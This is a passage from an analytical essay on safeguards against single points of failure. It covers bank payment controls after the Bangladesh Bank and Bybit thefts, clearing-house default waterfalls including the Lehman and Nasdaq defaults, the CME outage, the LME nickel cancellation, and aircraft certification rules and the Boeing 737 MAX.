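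Bybit also used AI to look for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu, a security researcher quoted in the article, says such systems often look for unusual patterns, so a transaction may appear normal if insiders were tricked into approving it. Investigators had recovered or frozen only about $40 million when the article was written.

### Delays, callbacks and limits

Another signature would probably not have prevented any of these losses unless the extra signer had used different information. Banks can also delay a payment, confirm it through a separate channel, or limit how much money can leave.

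A delay helps only if someone is likely to notice the problem and can still stop the payment. In the Bangladesh case, a 24-hour hold would have expired on Friday in New York, before anyone in Dhaka had read the messages. A hold until the end of the next day when both banks were open would have lasted through Monday, and by then Bangladesh Bank had told the New York Fed that the orders were fake. Citibank found its own mistake within a day, so even an overnight hold might have been enough.

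At 5% annual interest, a one-day delay to a $100 million payment costs the recipient about $14,000. The recipient also bears the risk that the payer will fail overnight, a risk that finality removes. If many banks delay payments at once, as they did after Herstatt closed, the whole market can stop. Conway and colleagues warn that even the timing controls some dealers use today could lead banks to hoard cash in a crisis. It is therefore better to reserve long delays for unusual payments, such as the first payment to a new recipient, and to exempt those with urgent deadlines.

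In a callback, the bank contacts the customer to confirm that an order is real. The New York Fed's questions to Dhaka were a kind of callback, but they failed because they went through the system the thieves controlled. A phone call to a number the bank already had on file would have been more independent.

The New York Fed could have had a rule to call only before paying an individual. If Reuters's source is right, that rule would have required no calls to Bangladesh Bank in the eight months before the theft, and it would have covered all four payments that the thieves kept. The payments would have had to wait until someone answered, and a former New York Fed employee said that clients often took up to three days to reply to Swift messages. Faster answers require both banks to have knowledgeable staff available at all hours. A callback also fails if the person who answers is an accomplice,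 and a panel appointed by Bangladesh's government suspected that insiders were involved.

**Amount limits.** A limit reduces the loss from a bad payment but doesn't make one less likely. It has to cap the total over a period, because otherwise thieves can split a large sum into smaller payments. The 35 orders from Bangladesh averaged about $27 million, so many of them might have passed a limit of $50 million per payment. A limit of $50 million per day would have at least halved the $101 million that went out.

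The same limit could stop a government from repaying a bond on time, which might put it in default. Banks therefore need a way to make exceptions, but whoever approves an exception can be deceived like any other approver. If exceptions are common, people may also start granting them with little thought.

A limit on each transfer would not have protected Bybit if the thieves could remove it once they controlled the wallet. Bybit could have limited the loss by dividing the money among several wallets, though moving funds would then have taken more work. The wallets would also have needed software from different suppliers, because thieves who compromised a shared supplier might have been able to empty them all.

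## How clearing houses contain a member's default

Linked settlement protects two banks on the day they exchange money. But many financial contracts run for months or years, and either side may fail before the last payment. A central counterparty (CCP), or clearing house, guarantees these contracts. It assumes that some members will eventually fail and collects money in advance so that the others still get paid.

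### Novation, netting and margin

Suppose a retailer agrees to buy 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a generator at €50 each, for delivery next winter. If they clear the trade, the clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, a step called novation. It sells the electricity to the retailer and buys it from the generator, both at €50. *Central Counterparty Management of Liquid and Prefunded Resources* (Heilbron and Schwartz, 2026) explains that the clearing house neither gains nor loses overall when the price changes, because it loses on one contract what it gains on the other. But if the retailer goes bankrupt, the clearing house must still honor its contract with the generator.

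Only approved firms, called clearing members, deal with the clearing house directly. They are mostly banks, brokers and large trading companies. Everyone else trades through a member, which guarantees its clients' trades.

Because the clearing house is on the other side of every trade, it can also net debts, or cancel them against each other. If A owes B $10 million, B owes C $10 million and C owes A $8 million, they would pay $28 million in total if they settled separately. With a clearing house in the middle, A pays in $2 million, C receives $2 million and B pays nothing. C also no longer depends on B to pay.

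The clearing house then collects two kinds of margin. Variation margin covers price changes that have already happened. If the price of electricity falls from €50 to €48, the retailer's contract loses €200,000 in value, and the retailer pays that sum to the clearing house, which passes it to the generator. The clearing house collects these payments at least once a day, which keeps large debts from building up.

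Initial margin is collateral against price changes while the clearing house gets rid of a defaulter's contracts. *Central Counterparty Default Waterfalls and Systemic Loss* (Ghamami, Paddrik and Zhang, 2023) reports that clearing houses for derivatives typically allow five days for this. European law requires enough margin on derivatives traded off exchanges to cover the loss in 99.5% of cases.

McLaughlin and Berndsen (2021), in *Why Is a CCP failure very unlikely?*, argue that uncovered losses should be very rare. Both work for LCH, a large clearing house in London. They take a company with a very poor credit rating and a 32% chance of default. If margin falls short only 0.5% of the time, the chance of an uncovered loss is 0.32 × 0.005, or 0.16%. This calculation assumes that defaults and large price moves are independent. In practice, a large price move may cause a trader to default, so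 margin is most likely to fall short when the clearing house needs it.

### The default waterfall

When a member defaults, the clearing house becomes exposed to price changes. It usually hedges first by making trades that gain value if the defaulter's portfolio loses value. It then auctions the portfolio to other members, and sometimes to outside firms. If the portfolio is losing money, the clearing house has to pay the winning bidder to take it. It may also move the defaulter's clients, with their contracts and collateral, to another member.

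The clearing house covers any loss in a fixed order, the default waterfall. Suppose that closing out the portfolio costs €500 million:

| Source of money | Available (€ million) | Used (€ million) | Loss remaining (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's initial margin | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Defaulter's contribution to the default fund | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Clearing house's own capital | 25 | 25 | 135 |
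| Other members' contributions to the default fund | 400 | 135 | 0 |

The other members lose about a third of their contributions and normally have to refill the fund, which gives them a reason to care whom the clearing house admits and how much margin it charges. The clearing house loses its own money before theirs, so that its managers have a reason to care too.

Large clearing houses usually follow the "cover two" rule, which requires the fund to cover a simultaneous default by the two largest members in extreme but plausible market conditions. The fund might still be too small if several medium-sized members failed, or if conditions were worse than anyone had thought plausible. In FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), John Davidson of the Options Clearing Corporation points out another hidden assumption, that the next several largest members will be able to take over the positions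 of the two that failed.

If the loss were €1 billion instead of €500 million, the fund would run out with €235 million still to cover. According to McLaughlin and Berndsen, the clearing house could then demand more cash from the surviving members, typically up to one, two or three times their original contributions. If that were not enough, it could pay members only part of the variation margin they had earned. For example, if members with winning positions were due €470 million that day, paying them half would cover the missing €235 million. As a last resort, it could cancel ("tear up") contracts, which would leave some firms without protection they had bought against price changes.

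McLaughlin and Berndsen conclude that these powers can eventually allocate any loss caused by defaults. In practice, though, the members who bear the loss must be able to survive it. A bank that receives half of what it expected, probably during a financial crisis, may be unable to pay what it owes to others.

These steps make up the clearing house's recovery plan. If the plan fails, or the clearing house runs out of cash, public authorities can take charge through a separate process called resolution. *The end of the waterfall* notes that they may also step in before the plan fails. The timing is difficult because waiting might let losses spread through the banks, while stepping in early would interrupt a plan that might have worked.

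Clearing houses have rarely used up their prefunded money. McLaughlin and Berndsen list four that did. Authorities or owners eventually liquidated a Paris sugar clearing house after 1974 and a palm oil one in Kuala Lumpur after 1983. In Hong Kong, the stock market crash of 1987 stopped trading for a week, and the futures clearing house survived by raising money from shareholders. A New Zealand clearing house tore up some contracts in 1989. International standards are now much stricter, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a modern clearing house would fail, but there are no recent examples of the later steps working.

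### Lehman Brothers at LCH

The best-known success is LCH's handling of Lehman Brothers' default in 2008. Lehman had 66,390 interest rate swaps there, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments calculated on an agreed sum. These sums totaled $9 trillion, but neither party pays the sum itself, so the amount at risk was far smaller.

On the morning of Monday, September 15, it was unclear whether Lehman could still pay, because it had met its margin calls in Paris a few hours earlier. LCH declared it in default at 9:15. By 9:40 six traders had begun hedging the portfolio at LCH's backup offices, according to an account hosted by LSEG, the group that now includes LCH. Other member banks had agreed in advance to lend the traders, who had to keep what they saw confidential. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reports that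 the team reviewed the risk daily and added hedges as the market moved. Between September 24 and October 3, LCH auctioned the portfolio in five parts, one for each currency.

The process used about a third of Lehman's margin, so neither LCH nor its other members lost anything. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) reports that nearly all the other clearing houses where Lehman held derivatives also closed its positions without exhausting its collateral.

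Some clearing houses came closer to a loss than LCH did. Varma notes in *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges* that the American clearing house CME had to pay about 1.5 times the available collateral to get rid of Lehman's interest rate positions. CME avoided a loss only because Lehman had left spare collateral for other kinds of trades.

### The Nasdaq default

Ten years later, a Norwegian trader caused a clearing house a much larger loss than Lehman had. Einar Aas was a direct member of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden, although many clearing houses do not admit individuals. He had bet that the gap between German and Nordic electricity prices would narrow. On September 10, 2018, it widened by €5.56, compared with a previous largest daily change since 2011 of €1.60. Aas could not pay the resulting margin call in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

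BIS found several weaknesses in how Nasdaq had set Aas's margin. Nasdaq based the margin on price moves over the previous year, then gave him a 50% discount because German and Nordic prices usually moved together. But Aas would lose money when they stopped moving together. Nasdaq also charged nothing extra for the size of his position, even though he held a large share of a shrinking market and would be hard to replace.

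Nasdaq held its first auction on September 11 and invited only four energy companies. The auction failed. Nasdaq had reportedly not hedged the portfolio because it feared its own trades would move the price. It then made some trades to reduce the risk and held a second auction the following evening, which succeeded but left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq paid €7 million, and the other members lost €107 million, about two-thirds of their €166 million fund. The members had two business days to cover the loss or face default themselves, according to Buli of Reuters.

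The timing was lucky, because Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reports that the fund had contained only €74 million that March, which would have left a gap of €33 million. Nasdaq also had further capital and a second, general fund to draw on, so a smaller fund would not necessarily have caused the clearing house to fail.

Many members blamed the auction. The price move was 39% larger than the margin was designed to cover, according to Risk.net's *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up*, and some members suspected a better auction would have kept the loss much smaller. Risk.net's *Hammer horror* quotes a trader at a losing bidder who thought the winner had probably "made a fortune". If so, the winner's profit came partly from members who had not been invited to bid.

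Nasdaq replied that it had chosen the companies most able to take on such a concentrated position, and that more bidders would have raised the risk of leaks. Anyone who sees the portfolio knows what the clearing house has to sell and can trade against it. Don Wilson, whose firm DRW bought many of Lehman's positions from CME, also thinks showing a portfolio too widely is a mistake, since bidders charge more when they know others have seen it.

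Marcus Addison of Eurex Clearing disagrees about hedging, arguing that nobody can offer a firm price for 20 minutes on a portfolio whose value is moving by €50 million to €100 million. Lehman's case seems to support him, but LCH was hedging in one of the world's largest markets. Nasdaq would have had to find willing traders in a small market where Aas had been among the biggest. Nasdaq would have done better to deal with this problem before the default, by charging Aas more margin as his position grew.

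The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor in 2021 for serious deficiencies, including insufficient margin calls. An appeal court reduced the fine to 250 million, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. But Finansinspektionen (2021) said it had not established that an error in the margin settings caused the losses. It is still uncertain how much of the €107 million was due to low margin and how much to the auction.

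### The 2025 rehearsal

Since real defaults are rare, clearing houses practice. On November 3, 2025, dozens of them around the world simulated the failure of the same large member, named A.C.M.E. ("A Clearing Member Everywhere"). *CIDS 2025* (2026), by the clearing houses' own association, CCP Global, reports that all but one of the participants hedged or closed out the imaginary portfolio in the time they had allowed. Bulusu (2026), in *CCP Global simulated default exercise points to resilience of clearing members*, gives the figure as 35 of 36, although only 35 clearing houses answered the association's survey. The remaining clearing house could not sell its whole portfolio and had to turn to its recovery plan.

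The 2025 default simulation was easier than a real default would be. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* (2026), written with four other regulators, found that most clearing houses used that day's prices instead of crisis prices. Some included only a few of the products that a large member would hold, and nobody had to pay for a bad bid.

Even so, 42% of clearing houses in CCP Global's survey received some faulty bids during the exercise, such as files in the wrong format or with plus and minus signs reversed, though none changed a result. Moving clients to a new member was harder, because the new member must first check the clients' credit and identity. Of the clearing houses that practiced this, 12% thought they had too few staff to do it in a real default.

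CCP Global concluded that simultaneous auctions caused no significant difficulties, but when the regulators surveyed 73 members and clients, some said they had skipped voluntary auctions or put off taking on new clients because they had compulsory work at another clearing house. Several clearing houses also wanted to borrow the same experienced traders. LCH had six such traders at work within 25 minutes in 2008, but a bank that has promised the same trader to several clearing houses can send that person to only one of them.

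### One large point of failure

Critics object that clearing replaces many small points of failure with one very large one, because every member depends on the clearing house. *The end of the waterfall* describes some clearing houses as "Too Important to Fail", and they have grown since. Default funds at 24 clearing houses held a record $107.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Risk.net's *CCP default funds grew to record size ahead of Iran war*.

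Clearing also reduces risk as well as moving it. Netting shrinks what firms owe one another, margin requirements make them set money aside, and a single organization can sell a failed member's portfolio in an orderly way while everyone else keeps trading. BIS notes that clearing houses kept working in 2008 even when trading between individual banks dried up. Clearing probably leads to fewer failures, but a much worse one if a large clearing house collapses. That has not happened under modern rules, so nobody can say from experience whether the trade-off is a good one.

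Having several clearing houses reduces this risk less than it seems to, because the same large banks belong to many of them. If one of these banks fails, all its clearing houses need bidders, traders and cash from the same surviving members on the same day. The cover-two rule applies to each clearing house separately, so it can fail to account for this common cause. Competition also gives clearing houses a reason to charge less margin to attract business.

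The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) found that British clearing houses could absorb the simultaneous default of several members during an extreme global slowdown. This result is more reassuring than the rehearsal about whether clearing houses have enough money, but it depends on the losses the Bank modeled.

Ghamami and colleagues show how much estimates of a clearing house's resilience depend on what a model includes. They studied American credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Including the positions that members guarantee for their clients lowered the clearing house's estimated resilience by 44%. Leaving out payments on uncleared trades overstated its stability by more than 58%.

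Clearing houses protect themselves by collecting cash from members as margin, but they collect the most when cash is scarce. They usually calculate initial margin from recent prices, so it rises after a turbulent week, when members with losing positions are also paying large sums in variation margin. A firm that has to pay within hours may sell whatever it can, which pushes prices further and leads to more margin calls. Margin calls therefore make the market more tightly coupled. In March 2020, during the pandemic market turmoil, a client defaulted at CME, and the member that had guaranteed the client lost an estimated $200 million.

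Clearing houses can limit how much margin rises in a crisis by always including past crises in the calculation, even after many calm years. This keeps margin higher in ordinary times, so members tie up more money, and some may trade less or stop clearing where clearing is optional.

In the Nasdaq case, the clearing house paid only about 6% of the loss beyond Aas's collateral. According to Ghamami and colleagues, a clearing house's own contribution is typically 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the initial margin it holds. A for-profit clearing house earns more in fees when people trade more, so it may be tempted to keep margin low if its members would bear most of the loss.

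A larger stake should weaken this temptation. Heilbron and Schwartz cite research by Huang and Takáts suggesting that clearing houses with more of their own money at risk match their resources better to their needs, though this may be because well-run clearing houses choose to put in more. Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing told FIA that contributing 10% of the default fund would cost his firm two years of profits. This is a serious objection to very large stakes, but a weak reason not to raise very small ones. A larger stake would still do more to make managers cautious than to help the clearing house absorb a big loss.

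Designers must also decide how much members should pay as initial margin and how much into the default fund. Suppose ten members each put up €10 million, and one defaults with a loss of €50 million. The clearing house can draw on only the defaulter's €10 million if all the money is initial margin, but on the full €100 million if it is all in the default fund.

In the model by Ghamami and colleagues, a dollar in the fund also prevents more losses across the wider financial system than a dollar of margin. When they gave their clearing house the average European mix of resources instead of the North American one, it withstood 13% more stress, and losses across the system were 5% lower. But a member who pays mostly into a shared fund is taking risks partly with other members' money. Chris Perkins of Citigroup complained after the Nasdaq default that spreading €107 million over 166 members was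 not "defaulter pays". A clearing house therefore needs enough margin to discourage reckless positions and a fund large enough to cover losses that exceed the margin.

### Clearing US Treasuries

The United States will soon rely much more on clearing houses. In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that will move most trading in US government bonds (Treasuries) through them. The rules apply to many ordinary purchases and sales from December 31, 2026, and to repo from June 30, 2027. In a repo, one firm sells bonds to another and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, so it works like a secured loan.

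Both dates are a year later than the SEC first planned. Mark Uyeda, the commissioner in charge, said in September that the agency did not intend to delay them again, according to Mondaq's *The Desk*. In October the SEC (2026) exempted some repo between affiliated companies and some involving foreign firms.

Until recently, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) was the only clearing house for Treasuries. The SEC approved a CME company in December 2025 and ICE Clear Credit in February 2026, but Mondaq's *Sponsored Repo And US Treasury Central Clearing* reports that FICC is still dominant. FICC's parent, DTCC, says that volume in the government securities division peaked at $13.2 trillion on December 1, 2025, before the new rules took effect.

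Treasuries are among the safest assets, so closing out a failed member might cause only a small loss, but the clearing house would need a great deal of cash. If a member fails to pay for $10 billion of bonds, the clearing house must still pay the sellers $10 billion that day, even though the bonds it receives are worth almost as much. Heilbron and Schwartz explain that clearing houses can arrange in advance to borrow this cash from their members. This works only if the members have cash to lend.

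FICC also wants a new fund to help it survive a member's bankruptcy. The SEC postponed its decision on the fund in September, according to *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review* (Corso, 2026). Smaller brokers complained that they would have to pay for the failure of the largest members.

### The CME outage

A clearing house's default fund does not protect it against operational failures such as an overheated data center. At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on Thanksgiving 2025, CME told clients in a one-line email that its futures and options markets had halted (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The cooling system had failed at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, which CME rents from CyrusOne. The markets stayed closed for more than ten hours, although no member had defaulted.

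Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that CyrusOne blamed its staff and contractors for not following the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the system. Some banks with their own computers at the site also went offline, and Risk.net's *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* reports that banks had to refuse trading and clearing business.

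CME had a backup data center near New York but did not use it. According to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025), CME expected the outage to be short. Moving a market to another site takes time and can cause errors, so waiting is reasonable if the repair will take 20 minutes. But each new estimate that the repair is nearly done is another reason to wait, so the market can stay closed for hours without anyone deciding that it should. CME could avoid this by setting a deadline in advance for switching sites, regardless of the latest estimate.

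The outage came on a quiet holiday night, but if a large member had defaulted during it, CME could not have hedged the member's portfolio in its own markets. CME Group (2026) says that a new backup site in Dallas has been open for client testing since June, as part of its move to Google's cloud. A distant site protects against another cooling failure in Aurora, but not against a software fault that affects both sites or another decision to wait before switching to the backup.

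### The canceled nickel trades

On March 8, 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and then canceled all the nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Nickel prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. Firms that had bet on lower prices, above all the Chinese producer Tsingshan, had to pay more margin or buy nickel back, and their buying pushed the price higher. That morning the price more than doubled to over $100,000 a metric ton.

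The LME's rules let it cancel trades, and its chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, decided to do so. He could still undo the trades because they had not reached settlement finality. At the morning's prices, the LME's clearing house would have had to demand almost $20 billion in margin, and the LME expected several members to default. Canceling the trades avoided this, but it took profits from everyone who had sold nickel at the higher prices.

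Two of these firms, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued for about $472 million. They argued, among other things, that the LME should have consulted them first. The High Court in London rejected their claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The judges found that the LME had acted lawfully but did not decide whether canceling the trades was the best choice.

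Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million in March 2025 over its controls rather than the cancellation. It found that only fairly junior staff were on duty overnight, and that nobody had trained them to recognize a disorderly market. Instead of alerting senior managers, they switched off the automatic limits meant to slow sudden price moves. The exchange thereby lost its best chance to avoid the choice Chamberlain later faced between mass defaults and canceling a morning's trades.

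The cancellation may also have weakened the discipline that margin is meant to impose on members. Heilbron and Schwartz argue that a clearing house without enough cash to withstand a huge price jump cannot credibly threaten to put its members into default. Members who expect a rescue have less reason to keep cash ready for margin calls. The LME has since introduced daily price limits, which give members more time to raise cash and make it less likely that one executive will have to decide which trades to cancel.

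## Aircraft designed to survive any single failure

CME could keep its markets closed until technicians had repaired the cooling, but an airliner has to keep flying after a part fails. Regulators therefore tell designers to assume that any part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that seems, and to show that the aircraft would survive.

Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations sets this requirement for American airliners, and Europe's CS 25.1309 is very similar. Under both rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Catastrophic failures must also be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on the American rule, interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour.

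A design has to meet both conditions. If one broken part would crash the aircraft, the designer cannot justify the design by calculating that the part will break only once in ten billion hours. A few failures are exceptions, such as an engine rotor bursting and throwing out fragments, and separate rules require designers to limit the danger from these.

### Where one in a billion comes from

In the 1960s, British regulators worked out how rare a catastrophic system failure had to be on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic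 failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each less than one occurrence per billion flight hours.

This limit still allows crashes over the life of a large fleet. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 80,000 hours, the fleet flies 400 million hours. A type of catastrophic failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of happening at least once in that time, and 100 such types would cause about 40 crashes. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed with the whole method, including the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, have proved acceptably safe in service.

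### From a list of functions to a fault tree

Designers first list what the aircraft must do, such as slow down on the runway or show the pilots their airspeed. They then consider what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly. Working incorrectly can be worse, because pilots know to check another instrument when the airspeed display goes blank, but may trust a false reading and slow down until the aircraft stalls.

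The designers classify each failure by its worst effect, which determines how rare it must be:

| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
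| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion, and never from a single failure |

For the worst two classes, engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and the events that could cause it branching out below. If several events must all happen, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one would be enough, they add them, which is approximately correct when the events are rare. They also work from the bottom up, asking what would happen if each component failed.

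Suppose an aircraft has two channels for controlling its elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, and needs only one channel to work. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit.

But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the beta-factor model used earlier for approvers gives a rate of 0.01 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. A third channel exposed to the same cause would barely help. To meet the limit, the designers would have to reduce the shared portion from 1% to 0.01%. The design would also break the ban on single failures, because the FAA counts multiple failures as one unless designers can show that they are independent.

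### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation also assumes that someone notices when a channel fails. Suppose the second channel is a standby that gives no warning if it fails, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it has already failed rises to about 1% just before each test and averages about 0.5%. The chance of losing the main channel while the standby is dead is then 0.005 × 1/100,000 per hour, or one in 20 million per hour. This is 50 times the limit, even though the two channels fail independently.

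Hidden failures like this were the main reason for the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the rules for new designs and took effect that September. Under the earlier rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more fault could cause a catastrophe. Designers must now eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical, and otherwise minimize how long the failures stay hidden.

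The rule is stricter if two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical, that the chance of the hidden failure being present is at most one in 1,000, and that the risk of catastrophe once it is present is at most about one in 100,000 per hour. The one-in-a-billion limit still applies to the combination. If the hidden failure is present one time in 1,000, the second failure must not happen more than about once in a million hours.

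Mechanics could meet the one-in-1,000 limit in the example by testing the standby every 100 hours. But a monitor that warned the crew as soon as the standby failed would be better, and the FAA prefers monitors to inspections.

Europe had adopted similar criteria in January 2020. Manufacturers and foreign regulators objected to an early American draft because differences between the two sets of rules would have forced companies to analyze the same design twice. The FAA removed most of the differences.

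### Separation and dissimilar computers

The fault tree is reliable only if the failures it treats as independent really are, so engineers also search for shared causes in three ways. They examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, such as a pipe that might leak onto wiring. They consider outside events, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tire, that could disable several systems at once. They also look for errors in specification, software, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

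Physical separation protects against many of the causes found in the first two searches. Designers can run the wiring for two channels along opposite sides of the fuselage and power each channel from a different generator, so that one fire or electrical fault does not disable both. The DC-10 that lost all its hydraulic lines at once lacked this separation.

Two identical computers running the same program will produce the same error at the same moment, so placing them far apart in the aircraft does not protect against software errors. One solution is dissimilar redundancy, which uses different designs for the same job. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two main types of flight-control computer with different processors and software. Each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers contains three different processors.

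Different programs are not fully independent, however. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to the same specification and then ran a million tests. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, apparently because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. If the specification is wrong, every program that follows it correctly will be wrong too.

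Many aircraft systems have too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore also relies on development assurance, in which engineers systematically check that the requirements are complete and that the design meets each one. This should catch many errors, but it does not produce a software failure rate that an engineer could enter in a fault tree.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. They sat higher and farther forward, which tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The resulting aircraft, the 737 MAX, had two angle-of-attack sensors,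 but MCAS used only one at a time.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem, and the aircraft landed safely. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same aircraft, which crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances the following March, and 157 people died.

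One faulty sensor had started each sequence. The single-failure rule did not prevent this because it applies only to failures that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major". The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure if it is rare enough.

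The rating depended on pilots recognizing and countering the problem quickly. Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote, Boeing recorded this result in successive versions of an internal document but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. The safety board also found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, and that these alarms would have made the problem harder to recognize.

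One test pilot's slow response does not show how often airline crews would respond too late, but the rating allowed for very few late responses. If the sensor failed once in 100,000 hours and only one crew in 100 responded too late, there would be a crash every 10 million hours, 100 times the permitted rate. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If a warning is recognizable and the response is manageable, designers may assume that the crew will succeed. But under the 2024 guidance, they should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

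Boeing originally designed MCAS to activate only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, dropped the G-force condition and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. A false angle-of-attack reading could then do much more harm, and no second kind of measurement had to confirm it.

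The chief project engineer who approved the change did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed had not heard about the change.

In December 2015 one Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

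The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. It initially retained approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

The Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA know the design better than most outsiders, and one of them asked about MCAS's single sensor in 2015. But they work for Boeing, whose schedule and costs depend on their decisions. In 2013 a Boeing team worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring more scrutiny and pilot training, so it planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. One of the employees authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described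 it as new. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had received the information in fragments, through disconnected groups, so that its staff did not understand how the whole system worked.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the crash, including problems with design, training and maintenance. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the ban on single failures had a serious weakness, because it might not apply when a manufacturer underestimated how bad a failure would be.

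Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required MCAS to use both sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The new software compares the two readings and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the wing flaps retracted. If they agree, MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

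Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. The redesigned MCAS may therefore fail to act when needed, but it is much less likely to act wrongly. This is a good tradeoff because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. A function essential to safe flight would need a third sensor, so that two could outvote a faulty one.

### Can anyone show that a failure is one in a billion?

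John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* that nobody can establish such a low failure rate before an aircraft enters service. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without that failure, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night more than 3,400 years.

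Even a very long test would show only how the aircraft behaves under test conditions. To certify engines, for instance, manufacturers fire dead birds into them, and experts have to judge whether the number, size and speed of the birds are realistic. Calculations avoid billions of hours of testing, but they depend on engineers having thought of every important failure and judged correctly which ones are independent, and nobody can verify those judgments to one part in a billion.

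Downer thinks airliners became reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, similar aircraft flew for a very large number of hours, and manufacturers investigated the accidents that revealed their mistakes. In 1988, for example, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Fatigue cracks had joined up in a way engineers had not expected, and the industry changed how it inspected and maintained older aircraft. Downer expects such surprises to become rarer as engineers learn from them, provided the design stays much the same, whereas Perrow thought accidents in complex systems would keep happening.

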